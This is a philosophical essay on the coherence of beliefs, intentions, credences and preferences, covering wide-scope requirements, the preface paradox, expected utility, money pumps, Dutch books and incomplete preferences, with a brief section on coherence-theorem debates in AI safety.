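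Wide scope may not avoid the problem entirely either. Suppose Ava psychologically cannot give up her belief. Then she can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by forming the intention. If she has a reason to comply, and reasons to do something are also reasons to take the necessary means, then she has a reason to intend to end human life. Kieran Setiya has made an argument of this kind, and some defenders of wide scope respond by rejecting the principle about means.

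The formulas also leave out time, and nobody can adjust all their attitudes instantly. It seems better to apply the requirements at each moment and excuse short delays than to say that a belief at one moment requires an intention a little later. By that later moment the agent can no longer change what it believed earlier, so it can comply only by forming the intention. A wide-scope requirement spread over time in this way works much like a narrow-scope one. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, suggests a grace period for adjusting attitudes, and doubts that anyone could say exactly how long it should be.

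On balance, the wide-scope version better describes which attitudes clash. The narrow-scope theorists are right that some ways of ending the clash are better than others, but a rule about which attitudes clash doesn't need to specify which ways are better.

### Beliefs and intentions that cannot all succeed

An author believes all 300 claims in her history book, but she admits in the preface that it no doubt contains mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if all 300 claims are right, the preface is wrong. Yet she seems more sensible than an author who thinks he has made no mistakes. If each claim independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent.

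This is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. The author does not violate consistency of belief as worded above, because she doesn't both believe and deny any single claim. But if rationality also required her to believe the conjunction of everything she believes, she would violate consistency by believing both that the book is free of mistakes and that it isn't.

The paradox therefore counts against stronger requirements, such as the requirement that all of a person's beliefs could be true together. Broome reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that anyone who isn't very complacent believes some of their beliefs are false. He thinks it would be implausibly demanding to forbid this. Other philosophers keep the stronger requirement and say that the author is incoherent but responding well to her evidence.

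Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, describes a similar case involving intentions. Michelle has enough money to visit only 19 of the 20 cathedrals on her trip. She plans to visit each of them anyway because she thinks at least one will be closed for renovation, although she knows she won't visit all 20.

Michelle resembles Bratman's video-game player, who tries to hit two targets knowing that it is impossible to hit both. But Michelle can visit any two of her cathedrals, so she doesn't violate consistency of intention, which as worded above applies only to pairs of intentions. One could also say that intentions come in degrees, as credences do, and that Michelle has a high degree of intention to visit each cathedral. A simpler suggestion is that she intends to visit each one if it is open and she can still afford it. Those intentions don't conflict even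 when taken together.

Some inconsistencies are too subtle to notice. A courier might have forty beliefs about boats, tides and opening hours that cannot all be true, but showing this would take a long proof. It seems harsh to call the courier irrational, so some philosophers limit the requirement to inconsistencies that the agent recognises. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, defines structural irrationality with a limit of this kind, requiring that it be transparent to the person that the attitudes cannot all succeed. This excuses the courier but not the writer of the history book, who knows that her beliefs are inconsistent.

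Rationality does not seem to require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Each belief has endless trivial consequences, and Gilbert Harman pointed out that nobody should clutter their mind with them. Fullhart and Martinez hold that failing to draw a conclusion is incoherent only if the person cares whether the conclusion is true.

### Weakness of will

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, to the authorities, but he doesn't intend to. By Broome's account, he violates enkrasia. Broome adds that Huck might still be more rational overall without the intention, because it might conflict with his deeply held moral beliefs. Rationality is a matter of degree, and someone with attitudes like Huck's may have to break one requirement to satisfy others.

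Fullhart and Martinez are inclined to exclude enkrasia from the requirements of coherence. A man may go on thinking "I ought to apologise, but I'm not going to" indefinitely, and his attitudes present an intelligible picture of the world, unlike those of someone who thinks both that he ought to apologise and that it is not the case that he ought to. It is also coherent to believe that one legally ought to pay a tax without intending to pay it. Enkrasia is plausible only for beliefs about what one ought to do all things considered, and some philosophers doubt that there is such an "ought".

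Broome defends enkrasia on the grounds that it makes deliberation practical. People spend a good deal of time working out what they ought to do, and this would be pointless if their conclusions had no bearing on what they intended. A smoker who concludes that she ought to quit but carries on is ignoring her own conclusion, which seems incoherent in a broad sense, though less starkly so than a contradiction. Broome concedes that enkrasia seems different in kind from the ban on contradictory beliefs, perhaps because complying with it can take a difficult act of will.

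In a study of such cases by Messerli, Fink and a co-author, participants considered it irrational to intend something against one's own value judgements, but significantly less irrational if one also judged that one ought to do it. Ordinary judgements therefore seem sensitive to a conflict between intentions and value judgements, which enkrasia does not cover because it mentions only beliefs about what one ought to do.

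### Conflicting desires

Nothing on the list concerns desires, and the simplest explanation is that a person's desires may conflict without the person being at fault. A father may want each of his two daughters, for her own sake, to win the same race. He knows that only one can win, but it would be absurd to tell him to give up either desire. It is also fine to want something you believe won't happen, as farmers do when they want rain during a drought.

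Intentions differ from desires, as Bratman argued, because people plan around them. If the father were training both runners, he couldn't rationally intend each of them to win.

Desires may still be subject to weaker requirements. If a woman dreads a flood and knows that a new wall would prevent it, but does not care whether the council builds one, something seems wrong with her attitudes, even if she has no influence over the council. Perhaps people should have some desire for whatever they believe is a means to what they want. This desire could be very weak, since many goals can be achieved by terrible means. For example, someone who wants a quieter street need have only a faint desire for the neighbours to die, even though their deaths would make it quieter.

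Strict requirements are more likely to apply to preferences, which compare options. Many philosophers think it is irrational to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Whether actions can be incoherent

Coherence can require the courier to intend to board the ferry, but it can't require the courier to reach the island. Broome thinks this is right, because a person's rationality depends only on their mind. A woman who intends to drink a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, is just as rational as she would be if it were gin.

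Broome gives the example of a man who intends to return a borrowed book to a friend and posts it. The book never arrives, and the man never finds out. He has not done what he intended, so in one sense his actions don't cohere with his intentions. But his mind is just as it would have been if the book had arrived, so he may be perfectly rational. Broome calls acts rational or irrational only in a derivative sense. An act is irrational if the attitude behind it is irrational, meaning that the person would be more rational without that attitude.

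Theories of rationality generally concentrate on intentions. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, says this is because intentions, unlike actions, seem to be under an agent's rational control, but thinks that actions should have the main role. *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) sets out a theory in which means-end rationality connects one action with another. For example, someone who is making a cake makes the batter as a means to making the cake.

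Most of the ends people pursue take time and are partly vague. Tenenbaum argues that someone pursuing such an end can be rational at every moment and still be irrational over the period as a whole. Suppose a man baking a cake stops to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of listening will never make the difference between an acceptable cake and a ruined one, so at each moment he may prefer to go on listening. But if he never stops listening, there will be no cake. To pursue a vague end, people must sometimes do something other than what they most prefer at that moment.

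The argument depends on the vagueness, because the courier on the quay has a definite last moment at which it can walk aboard and so cannot drift past its deadline in this way. The argument does not refute Broome's main claim, since he could say that the fault lies in the baker's attitudes over the whole afternoon. But it is a good reason not to judge people's coherence only from their attitudes at a single moment.

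Brunero objects that agents can be incoherent before they have begun to act. Suppose someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow and believes she must register online. Registration is about to close, and she still does not intend to register. Her attitudes already clash, even though she has done nothing yet towards swimming in the race and so there is no action to assess.

Tenenbaum allows for gaps in actions, as when a baker is listening to the radio, and suggests that an action can begin with a gap, as soon as someone forms the intention. Brunero replies that a gap must be part of a larger action. If a swimmer intends to race but never does anything about it, there is no larger action for the gap to belong to, just as there is no hole once someone has eaten the doughnut. Brunero seems right about this case, so a complete theory would probably have to assess attitudes as well as extended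 actions.

### What incoherent attitudes have in common

Daoust counts at least 25 requirements of coherence that philosophers have proposed, from traditions as different as Aristotelian ethics, decision theory and the study of credences, and argues that nobody has yet found a property that unites them. Alex Worsnip looks for one in people's disposition to revise incoherent attitudes when they are fully aware of having them. Others look for one in reasons, in the conditions under which attitudes succeed, or in the beliefs that intentions may involve.

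Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord explain incoherence as a failure to respond to reasons. On this view, a person's attitudes are incoherent if there is no situation in which reasons adequately support all of them at once. Contradictory beliefs fit this view well, because no evidence adequately supports both p and not-p.

The difficulty is that reasons often leave people free to choose. Fink imagines someone who intends to heal from a deep trauma, intends not to smoke, and has sufficient evidence to believe that healing is impossible without smoking. This person's reasons permit both intentions and the belief, but the three attitudes are still incoherent together. The courier could be a simpler example. It may have been free to deliver by noon or in the evening, and so free to board the 10:15 or not. None of its attitudes is unreasonable on its own.

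Kolodny and Lord reply that adopting an intention can change one's reasons, so once the courier has settled on noon, it has a decisive reason to board. But this comes close to saying that Jo's murderous plan creates a reason to use the cleaver. Kiesewetter argues instead that anyone who keeps an intention they won't carry out is liable to waste time and effort on it. That is true of the courier, which has turned down other work. It is less convincing for a bored hospital patient who intends to finish a crossword by noon, knows she must now decide to ask for a pencil, and doesn't. She has nothing else to do, but her attitudes clash as much as the courier's do.

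Fullhart and Martinez propose that attitudes are coherent if they could all succeed together. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. More exactly, a description of the attitudes someone has and lacks is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which every attitude the person has succeeds and the description is still correct. The last condition rules out the courier's attitudes. In any world where the courier delivers by noon and is right that this takes an intention to board, it has the intention it was described as lacking, so the description is no longer correct.

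The account also extends to credences, which can be more or less accurate but not simply true or false. A set of credences is incoherent if some other set would be more accurate whatever the facts were. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. One common measure of inaccuracy adds the squared distances from the truth, where 1 stands for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. If it rains, her total is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If it doesn't, her total is 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85. Her credences are incoherent because credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would give lower totals in both cases, 0.245 if it rains and 0.845 if it doesn't.

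The father who wants each of his two daughters to win the race is a problem for this account, because his desires cannot both come true. Fullhart and Martinez reply that conflicting desires can be coherent if they are only instrumental. Someone who wants to leave a party to sleep and to stay to have fun could, in another possible world, both sleep and have fun. The father wants each victory for its own sake, and they accept that such conflicting desires are incoherent, which seems harsh. They also suggest that a desire might succeed if its object is desirable, whether or not it comes about. Each daughter's victory may well be desirable, but this suggestion makes desires much more like beliefs than they first appeared.

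The historian is a harder case because her beliefs cannot all be true, which makes her incoherent on this account, yet she doesn't seem irrational. The account also seems to count weakness of will as coherent, since the smoker's belief that she ought to quit can be true while she goes on intending to smoke. Fullhart and Martinez are willing to accept that result. Fink avoids it by holding that an intention fully succeeds only if it is not true that one ought to do the opposite, so the smoker's belief and intention cannot both succeed. But anyone who doubts that weakness of will is incoherent will also doubt that intentions have this condition of success.

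Cognitivism is the theory that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If this is right, some requirements on intentions might follow from requirements on beliefs. The courier believes that it will deliver by noon, and that it will do so only if it intends to board the 10:15. If it does not believe that it intends to board, it has failed to draw an obvious conclusion.

Bratman's cyclist is a problem for cognitivism because he intends to stop at the bookshop without believing that he will. Cognitivism faces a more serious problem even if intentions do involve beliefs. Suppose the courier wrongly concludes that it intends to board. Its beliefs are now coherent, but it still doesn't intend to board and will still be on the quay at 10:15. Its original mistake was practical, and making its beliefs coherent hasn't corrected that mistake.

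## Coherent preferences and expected utility

Requirements such as means-end coherence forbid particular combinations of attitudes. Decision theory sets a mathematical standard for all of an agent's preferences together. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign numbers to its beliefs and desires so that it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

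### A choice of crossings

Suppose that one morning the courier has two ways to reach the island by noon. The ferry is free, because the courier has a season ticket, but it sails only in a calm sea. A fishing boat sails in any weather and charges £30. It leaves before anyone knows whether the ferry will sail, and if the courier misses both, the parcel will arrive in the evening. Thoma sets out such choices in a format that became standard after Leonard Savage's work of 1954, with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world:

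| | Calm sea (credence 0.8) | Rough sea (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the ferry | On time, no fare: 10 | Evening, no fare: 0 |
| Take the fishing boat | On time, £30 fare: 7 | On time, £30 fare: 7 |

The numbers from 0 to 10 are utilities, which measure how much the courier wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A, s)

where the sum runs over the states, P(s) is the courier's credence in state s, and u(A, s) is the utility of what A brings about in that state. Waiting for the ferry has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking the boat has 7, so the courier should wait. If its credence in a calm sea fell below 0.7, it should take the boat. A courier that prefers the boat while holding the attitudes in the table is incoherent, though the formula, like a wide-scope requirement, doesn't tell it which attitude to change.

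Nothing so far explains where a number like 7 comes from, or why the courier should care about averages when it will make this delivery only once and no outcome in the table is worth 8.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with both points by starting from preferences. They considered lotteries with known chances, such as a 70 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of another. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

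- **Completeness:** the agent weakly prefers X to Y or Y to X.
- **Transitivity:** if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Independence:** if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same chances, provided that Z isn't certain.
- **Continuity:** if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it strictly prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

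The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o)

Here p_X(o) is the chance of outcome o in lottery X.

To see how this gives meaning to the 7, suppose the courier's best outcome has utility 10 and its worst has utility 0. Suppose also that it can choose between crossing on time for £30 and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. It will prefer the lottery when p is close to 1 and the crossing when p is close to 0. If it is indifferent when p is 0.7, the utility of the crossing is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The courier doesn't need to care about average utility, because the scale is built so that the courier's preferences follow it.

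The end points are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can't meaningfully say that the courier wants one outcome twice as much as another. But we can say that the step from 0 to 7 is bigger than the step from 7 to 10.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* illustrates this with Maurice Allais's paradox. In a standard version, people choose between a million pounds for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million)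 + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second requires the opposite. The two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance of an outcome that both options share, a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, and under independence a shared outcome should not affect which option people prefer.

### Deriving credences as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the chances as given, but nobody tells the courier the chance of a calm sea. If we already knew the courier's utilities, we could work out its credence from its preferences. For example, if it has the utilities in the table and finds the two crossings equally attractive, its credence in a calm sea must be 0.7. But we used known chances to measure those utilities, so this method seems circular.

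Frank Ramsey avoided this circle in an essay he wrote in 1926. He first looked for a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half, which he could identify without assuming any numbers. Suppose the courier would rather be on time than late and doesn't care how a coin lands for its own sake. It is offered a choice between "on time if heads, late if tails" and the reverse. If it is indifferent between the two, its credence in heads is one half, since otherwise it would prefer the gamble that gives the better outcome on the likelier side.

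We can then use the coin to measure utilities. If the courier is indifferent between some outcome and a toss for the best or the worst, that outcome has a utility of 5, halfway between them. An outcome it values equally with a toss between outcomes at 5 and 10 has a utility of 7.5. Further tosses narrow the range around the £30 crossing, which has a utility of 7. We can use these utilities to measure the courier's other credences, including its credence in a calm sea.

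Savage turned this idea into a theorem. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. The theorem requires the agent to have preferences over a vast range of acts, and *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* includes the complaint that some of these are impossible. For example, the courier would have to rank an act that brings the parcel over by ferry even when no ferry sails. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids such acts by attaching preferences to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does.

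These theorems show what follows if an agent's preferences meet the axioms, but not that anyone's preferences should meet them. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that they should.

### A money pump

Gustafsson retells an example that Donald Davidson and two colleagues published in 1955. A job candidate holds contract A, for a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is for an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is for an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the preferred contract offers more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. The dean lets her exchange A for C, C for B, and B for A, charging $20 each time. She then has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

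This simple version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the candidate knows that three offers are coming, she can predict that she would take the last one and end up with A, $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C after the first exchange, because she prefers C to A by more than the $20 she paid.

Gustafsson therefore uses a pump that works on people with foresight. The candidate knows in advance that the dean will make up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the matter:

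1. She can pay $20 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C, also free.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. She could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer, but given her preferences, she can't expect to carry out that plan.

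In practice, people don't let others exploit them indefinitely. Gustafsson replies that someone who changes their preferences to escape has learned the argument's lesson. He offers similar arguments for the other axioms, though for Continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. Some people who violate Continuity would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk, however small, so an exploiter could charge them that sum for removing as small a risk as the exploiter likes.

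### A Dutch book

A similar argument applies to credences. Titelbaum points out in *Decision Theory* that a bet that pays £1 if p is true, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value in pounds equal to one's credence in p. If small sums of money matter to the courier in proportion to their size, that is the most it should pay for the bet.

Suppose that the courier has a credence of 0.6 that the ferry will sail and 0.41 that it won't. A bookmaker sells it a £1 bet on each at those prices, for a total of £1.01. Exactly one of the bets will pay out:

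| | The ferry sails | The ferry doesn't sail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet that it sails, bought for £0.60 | +£0.40 | −£0.60 |
| Bet that it doesn't, bought for £0.41 | −£0.41 | +£0.59 |
| Total | −£0.01 | −£0.01 |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If the courier's credences added up to 0.99, the bookmaker would instead buy the two bets from it for £0.99 and collect £1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a theorem shows that any set of betting prices that breaks the laws of probability allows a Dutch book. Credences that obey those laws are safe from a Dutch book of this kind.

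The courier might accept either bet alone and still refuse to buy both, because it can see that £1.01 is too much to pay for a certain £1. So the argument also needs the assumption that someone who would pay a fair price for each bet would pay the sum of those prices for both. This is natural for small stakes, but an agent that refuses the second bet avoids the loss without changing its credences.

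### What the loss reveals

Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes the general form of these arguments, which aim to show that a bookmaker could present someone who violates a requirement with a decision problem in which she would act to her own guaranteed disadvantage. The bookmaker must know no more than she does, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent.

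Such a situation may never arise, but Gustafsson holds that this is irrelevant, since whether people are rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. His principle is plausible, but it is a premise of the argument and needs its own defence. David Lewis had a different view of the purpose of Dutch books. He remarked that crooked bookmakers are rare and that people who recognise one in time can refuse to deal with him.

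On this view, exploitability is a symptom of irrationality, not what makes an agent irrational. The courier's two bets together pay £1 for certain, but it values them at £1 when they are described as a sum of money and at £1.01 when they are described as two bets. It values the same thing inconsistently, whether or not anyone exploits this. The candidate's preferences have a similar fault. If the dean let her take any one of the three contracts for free, she would prefer another to whichever she took. Gustafsson notes that the 1955 example may have been meant to show this kind of regret.

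Treating the loss as only a symptom of some fault seems the better account, but it also makes the arguments less powerful, because one then has to identify the fault. That is easy for cyclical preferences and for credences that add up to 1.01, but much harder for preferences that are merely incomplete.

### Options the agent cannot rank

Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to one side. If she is, she will now prefer that side, just as someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains eleven. If she still has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences violate Completeness. Having to choose doesn't give her a preference, because she can pick one arbitrarily.

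Completeness has become important in debates about advanced AI. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* refers to a "large family of coherence theorems" that lead to the same set of principles. Writers on AI safety have often taken such theorems to show that an agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a plan that is worse for it than another it could have followed. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern such losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem, which is also often cited, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

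Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences lead to losses, but his argument has substantive premises, so it isn't a theorem. Thornley rejects one of those premises. Suppose the owner of the egg can exchange it for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between the items in either exchange, so she might make both and end up a dollar poorer. But she might also stop after the first, so her preferences don't force her to lose the dollar.

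Gustafsson constructs a stronger case. Suppose that the owner's lack of preference survives differences of a dollar or two, and that she will receive these offers in order, until she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1 as well.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third, she may end up paying $1 for the album, which is worse than getting it free, and she can't get anything she prefers to the album. If she is cautious, she therefore takes the album at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she may end up paying $2 for the egg, and she expects to get nothing better than the egg minus $1. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays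 $1 for an egg she could have kept for nothing.

Thornley proposes that the agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the simple case, an owner who has given up the egg will not accept the egg minus a dollar. The policy also removes the risks that Gustafsson's argument depends on. An owner who has refused the free album won't pay for it at the fourth offer, and one who has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't pay $2. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to getting the egg or the album for free, so caution is no longer a reason to pay.

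The policy never makes such agents act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee their later options. Suppose an agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. It strictly prefers A to B, so the policy rules out B, even though the agent strictly prefers B to C. By transitivity, it also strictly prefers A to C. Both options were therefore worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have taken A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this kind of claim with formal theorems.

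John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences trade only for things they strictly prefer. Thornley points out, in a passage included in *Why not subagents*, that such an agent would refuse to trade the egg for the album even if it knew it could then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar.

In his discussion of resolute choice, Gustafsson had considered a similar policy, on which agents follow a plan as long as they don't prefer to abandon it. He asks what would be irrational about abandoning the plan. By the fourth offer the free album is gone, and the owner's refusal of it is like money already spent. If she doesn't prefer the egg to the album minus $1, she violates no requirement by taking the album minus $1.

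He may be right about that, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires and Thornley is asking what a capable artificial agent would do. An agent can have good reason to adopt a policy that protects it from loss and has no downside, even if rationality doesn't require it to. The candidate with cyclical preferences has no such remedy. She could escape the dean by sticking to a plan, but she would at some point have to turn down a contract she prefers, just as the resolute toxin drinker has to drink when he would rather not. The owner of the egg only has to choose between options that her preferences don't rank. The money-pump argument is therefore much weaker for Completeness than for the ban on cycles. This also affects the rest of Gustafsson's case, since his arguments for the other three axioms rely on Completeness.

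### What counts as an outcome

The axioms may also demand too little. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises this function just as well as a courier does. A twitching robot isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense, so Shah concluded that being able to describe a system as a maximiser doesn't show that it has goals.

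This is possible because the utilities can depend on whole histories. John Broome raised the same difficulty about people. In his example, which Gustafsson also discusses, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but the man explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, and not if he could have gone to Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, he is ranking four outcomes in a consistent order, and there is no cycle.

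His explanation is reasonable, but anyone could defend their choices in the same way. The job candidate could claim that contract A after an exchange is a different outcome from contract A before it. Someone who makes Allais's two choices could say that getting nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than getting nothing in other circumstances. If every difference in circumstances creates a new outcome, no sequence of choices can violate Transitivity.

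Broome argues that the requirements of rationality have no force unless there are limits on what people can rationally care about. Gustafsson adopts such a limit, treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The mountaineer may care about cowardice, but not about the bare fact that a different alternative was available. This limit gives the theory content again, but it means we have to judge whether someone's concerns are sensible before we can say whether their preferences form a cycle. We were supposed to be able to recognise incoherence without making that judgment.

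The same issue arises when someone infers goals from behaviour. Suppose a person pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come back. That looks like a money pump to an observer who records only where people are, but the traveller wanted the visit. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but maintains that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. The connection holds if we restrict what the utilities can depend on. For example, a courier that cares only about when the parcel arrives and how much money is left can't be maximising expected utility if it pays to drive in circles all morning. The axioms don't supply this restriction, so it has to come from evidence about the agent, such as how it was built or trained.

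### Real states or a useful description

If an agent satisfies Savage's axioms and its concerns are reasonable, Savage's theorem provides credences and utilities that fit its preferences, but doesn't show that anything inside the agent corresponds to them. *Decision Theory* takes the modest view that rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility, but need not do so explicitly or even have the concept. On this view, expected utility theory assesses the results of a decision procedure without describing it.

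Lyle Zynda and others have pointed out that different numbers could fit the same preferences. For example, we could replace each credence P with b = 9P + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. The courier's credence of 0.8 in a calm sea becomes 8.2, and its credence of 0.2 in a rough sea becomes 2.8. These add to 11 instead of 10, so they break the laws of probability even on their own scale. But if the courier ranks acts by the sum of (b − 1)/9 × u, it will make the same choices as before. The preferences alone therefore don't show that its real degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

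The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that the standard numbers are still the best explanation of the agent's preferences. That is a reasonable argument against an odd scale like this one, which seems only to restate the old credences in different numbers. It is less convincing when a very different mechanism could produce the same choices. One courier program might store an estimate that the sea will be calm and use it to choose boats, set arrival times and warn customers. Another might look up each answer in a long table. If their choices match, Savage's theorem assigns them the same credences, but only the first has a single state that functions as a belief about the sea.

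The as-if reading creates a problem for the Dutch book argument. Savage's theorem assigns no credences to an agent that violates his axioms. So if credences are only what the theorem derives from coherent preferences, nobody can have credences of 0.6 and 0.41. Anyone who criticises such credences must assume that they are real states, or at least have another way to measure them. The as-if reading also treats the courier's utilities as only a summary of its preferences, so the ferry's higher expected utility can't explain why the courier preferred it.

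### No place for a plan

Even if credences and utilities are real states of the courier's mind, they don't include its intentions. In the original clash, the courier intends to deliver by noon and believes it must board the 10:15 to do so, but does not intend to board. Boarding can have the highest expected utility, in which case decision theory implies that the courier acts irrationally if it stays on the quay at 10:15. But the theory can't describe what is wrong at nine o'clock, when the courier may have coherent preferences and credences and rank boarding above every alternative, yet still not have decided to board.

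Gustafsson rejects including past decisions in the descriptions of outcomes, which would let "arrives by ferry, as planned" have a higher utility than "arrives by ferry". He thinks a past decision doesn't in itself give anyone a reason to stick to it, so caring about a plan for its own sake is irrational. Including decisions would also bring back the problem of emptiness, since a suitable plan could excuse almost any choice.

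Under Thornley's policy, by contrast, turning down the egg doesn't make its owner value the album more. It only limits what she will accept later, much as Bratman's planner rules out options that conflict with an earlier decision without changing how much he wants them.

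## Whether coherence is a condition of agency, and why it matters

Some philosophers think that nothing can have preferences or intentions unless they fit together fairly well. The courier at nine o'clock lacks one intention it needs and is still an agent. But another courier might "intend" to deliver the parcel and never take a step towards delivering it, "believe" both that the ferry sails and that it doesn't, and head for the harbour as often after a cancellation as before. It is hard to say what "intend" and "believe" describe here. If they describe nothing, this courier has no intentions or beliefs, so it cannot act for reasons.

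### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Davidson argued for this conclusion in several essays by asking how one person could find out what another believes and wants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An interpreter cannot observe attitudes directly and has only a person's behaviour, speech and circumstances to go on.
2. Any piece of behaviour fits many different combinations of beliefs and desires.
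3. To choose among these combinations, the interpreter has to assume that the person's attitudes largely fit with each other and with what the person does.
4. So if someone's behaviour showed no such pattern, an interpreter could not find any attitudes in it.
5. There is nothing more to having attitudes than what a fully informed interpreter could find.
6. So a being whose behaviour showed no such pattern would have no attitudes.

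Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* illustrates the second and third steps with an example. Tim intends to drink a beer and walks to the fridge, so an observer concludes that he believes there is beer in it. But if Tim's attitudes need not fit together, he could just as well believe that the fridge is empty and that the only beer is in the garage. The observer can rule this out only by assuming that Tim is coherent.

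The observer doesn't have to assume that Tim is responding well to his reasons. Perhaps Tim should be at a child support hearing, and should suspect that his brother has drunk the beer. Many readers have taken Davidson to mean that interpreters must see people as believing the truth and pursuing the good. Worsnip doubts this reading, and points out that people often fail to do what they have most reason to do.

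The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, because the earlier ones concern only what an interpreter could discover. Someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain can say that a person might have incoherent beliefs that no interpreter could identify. Davidson also argued, without relying on an interpreter, that a belief gets its content partly from its connections with other beliefs. If someone "believes" that the ferry is late, but not that ferries are boats, that they carry people or that lateness has to do with time, it is unclear what makes this a belief about a ferry. This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that many of a person's beliefs must cohere. Davidson accepted that people are often irrational, and thought that we can recognise a lapse only against a background of attitudes that mostly make sense.

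### Dispositions to revise

Worsnip keeps Davidson's link between coherence and having attitudes but requires only a disposition to be coherent. On Worsnip's account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them tends to give up at least one under "conditions of full transparency". These conditions hold when people know and consciously believe that they have the attitudes, without deceiving themselves or keeping the attitudes in separate parts of the mind, but people needn't realise that the attitudes break a rule. The account also covers the absence of an attitude, so a person may resolve a clash by forming an intention.

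In an example slightly adapted from Worsnip, a woman intends to tell her friend that the friend's partner is cheating. She believes that today is her last chance and that she can do it only by phone, but she does not intend to phone. This is easy to understand if she dreads the call and never thinks about it together with her goal. But suppose she says sincerely that she intends to tell her friend, that phoning today is the only way, and that she has no intention of phoning. Worsnip thinks this sounds like a joke, because she can't really intend to tell her friend. She may wish to, or think that it would be good to. Wishes differ from intentions partly because a person can keep a wish while fully aware that she is doing nothing to fulfil it.

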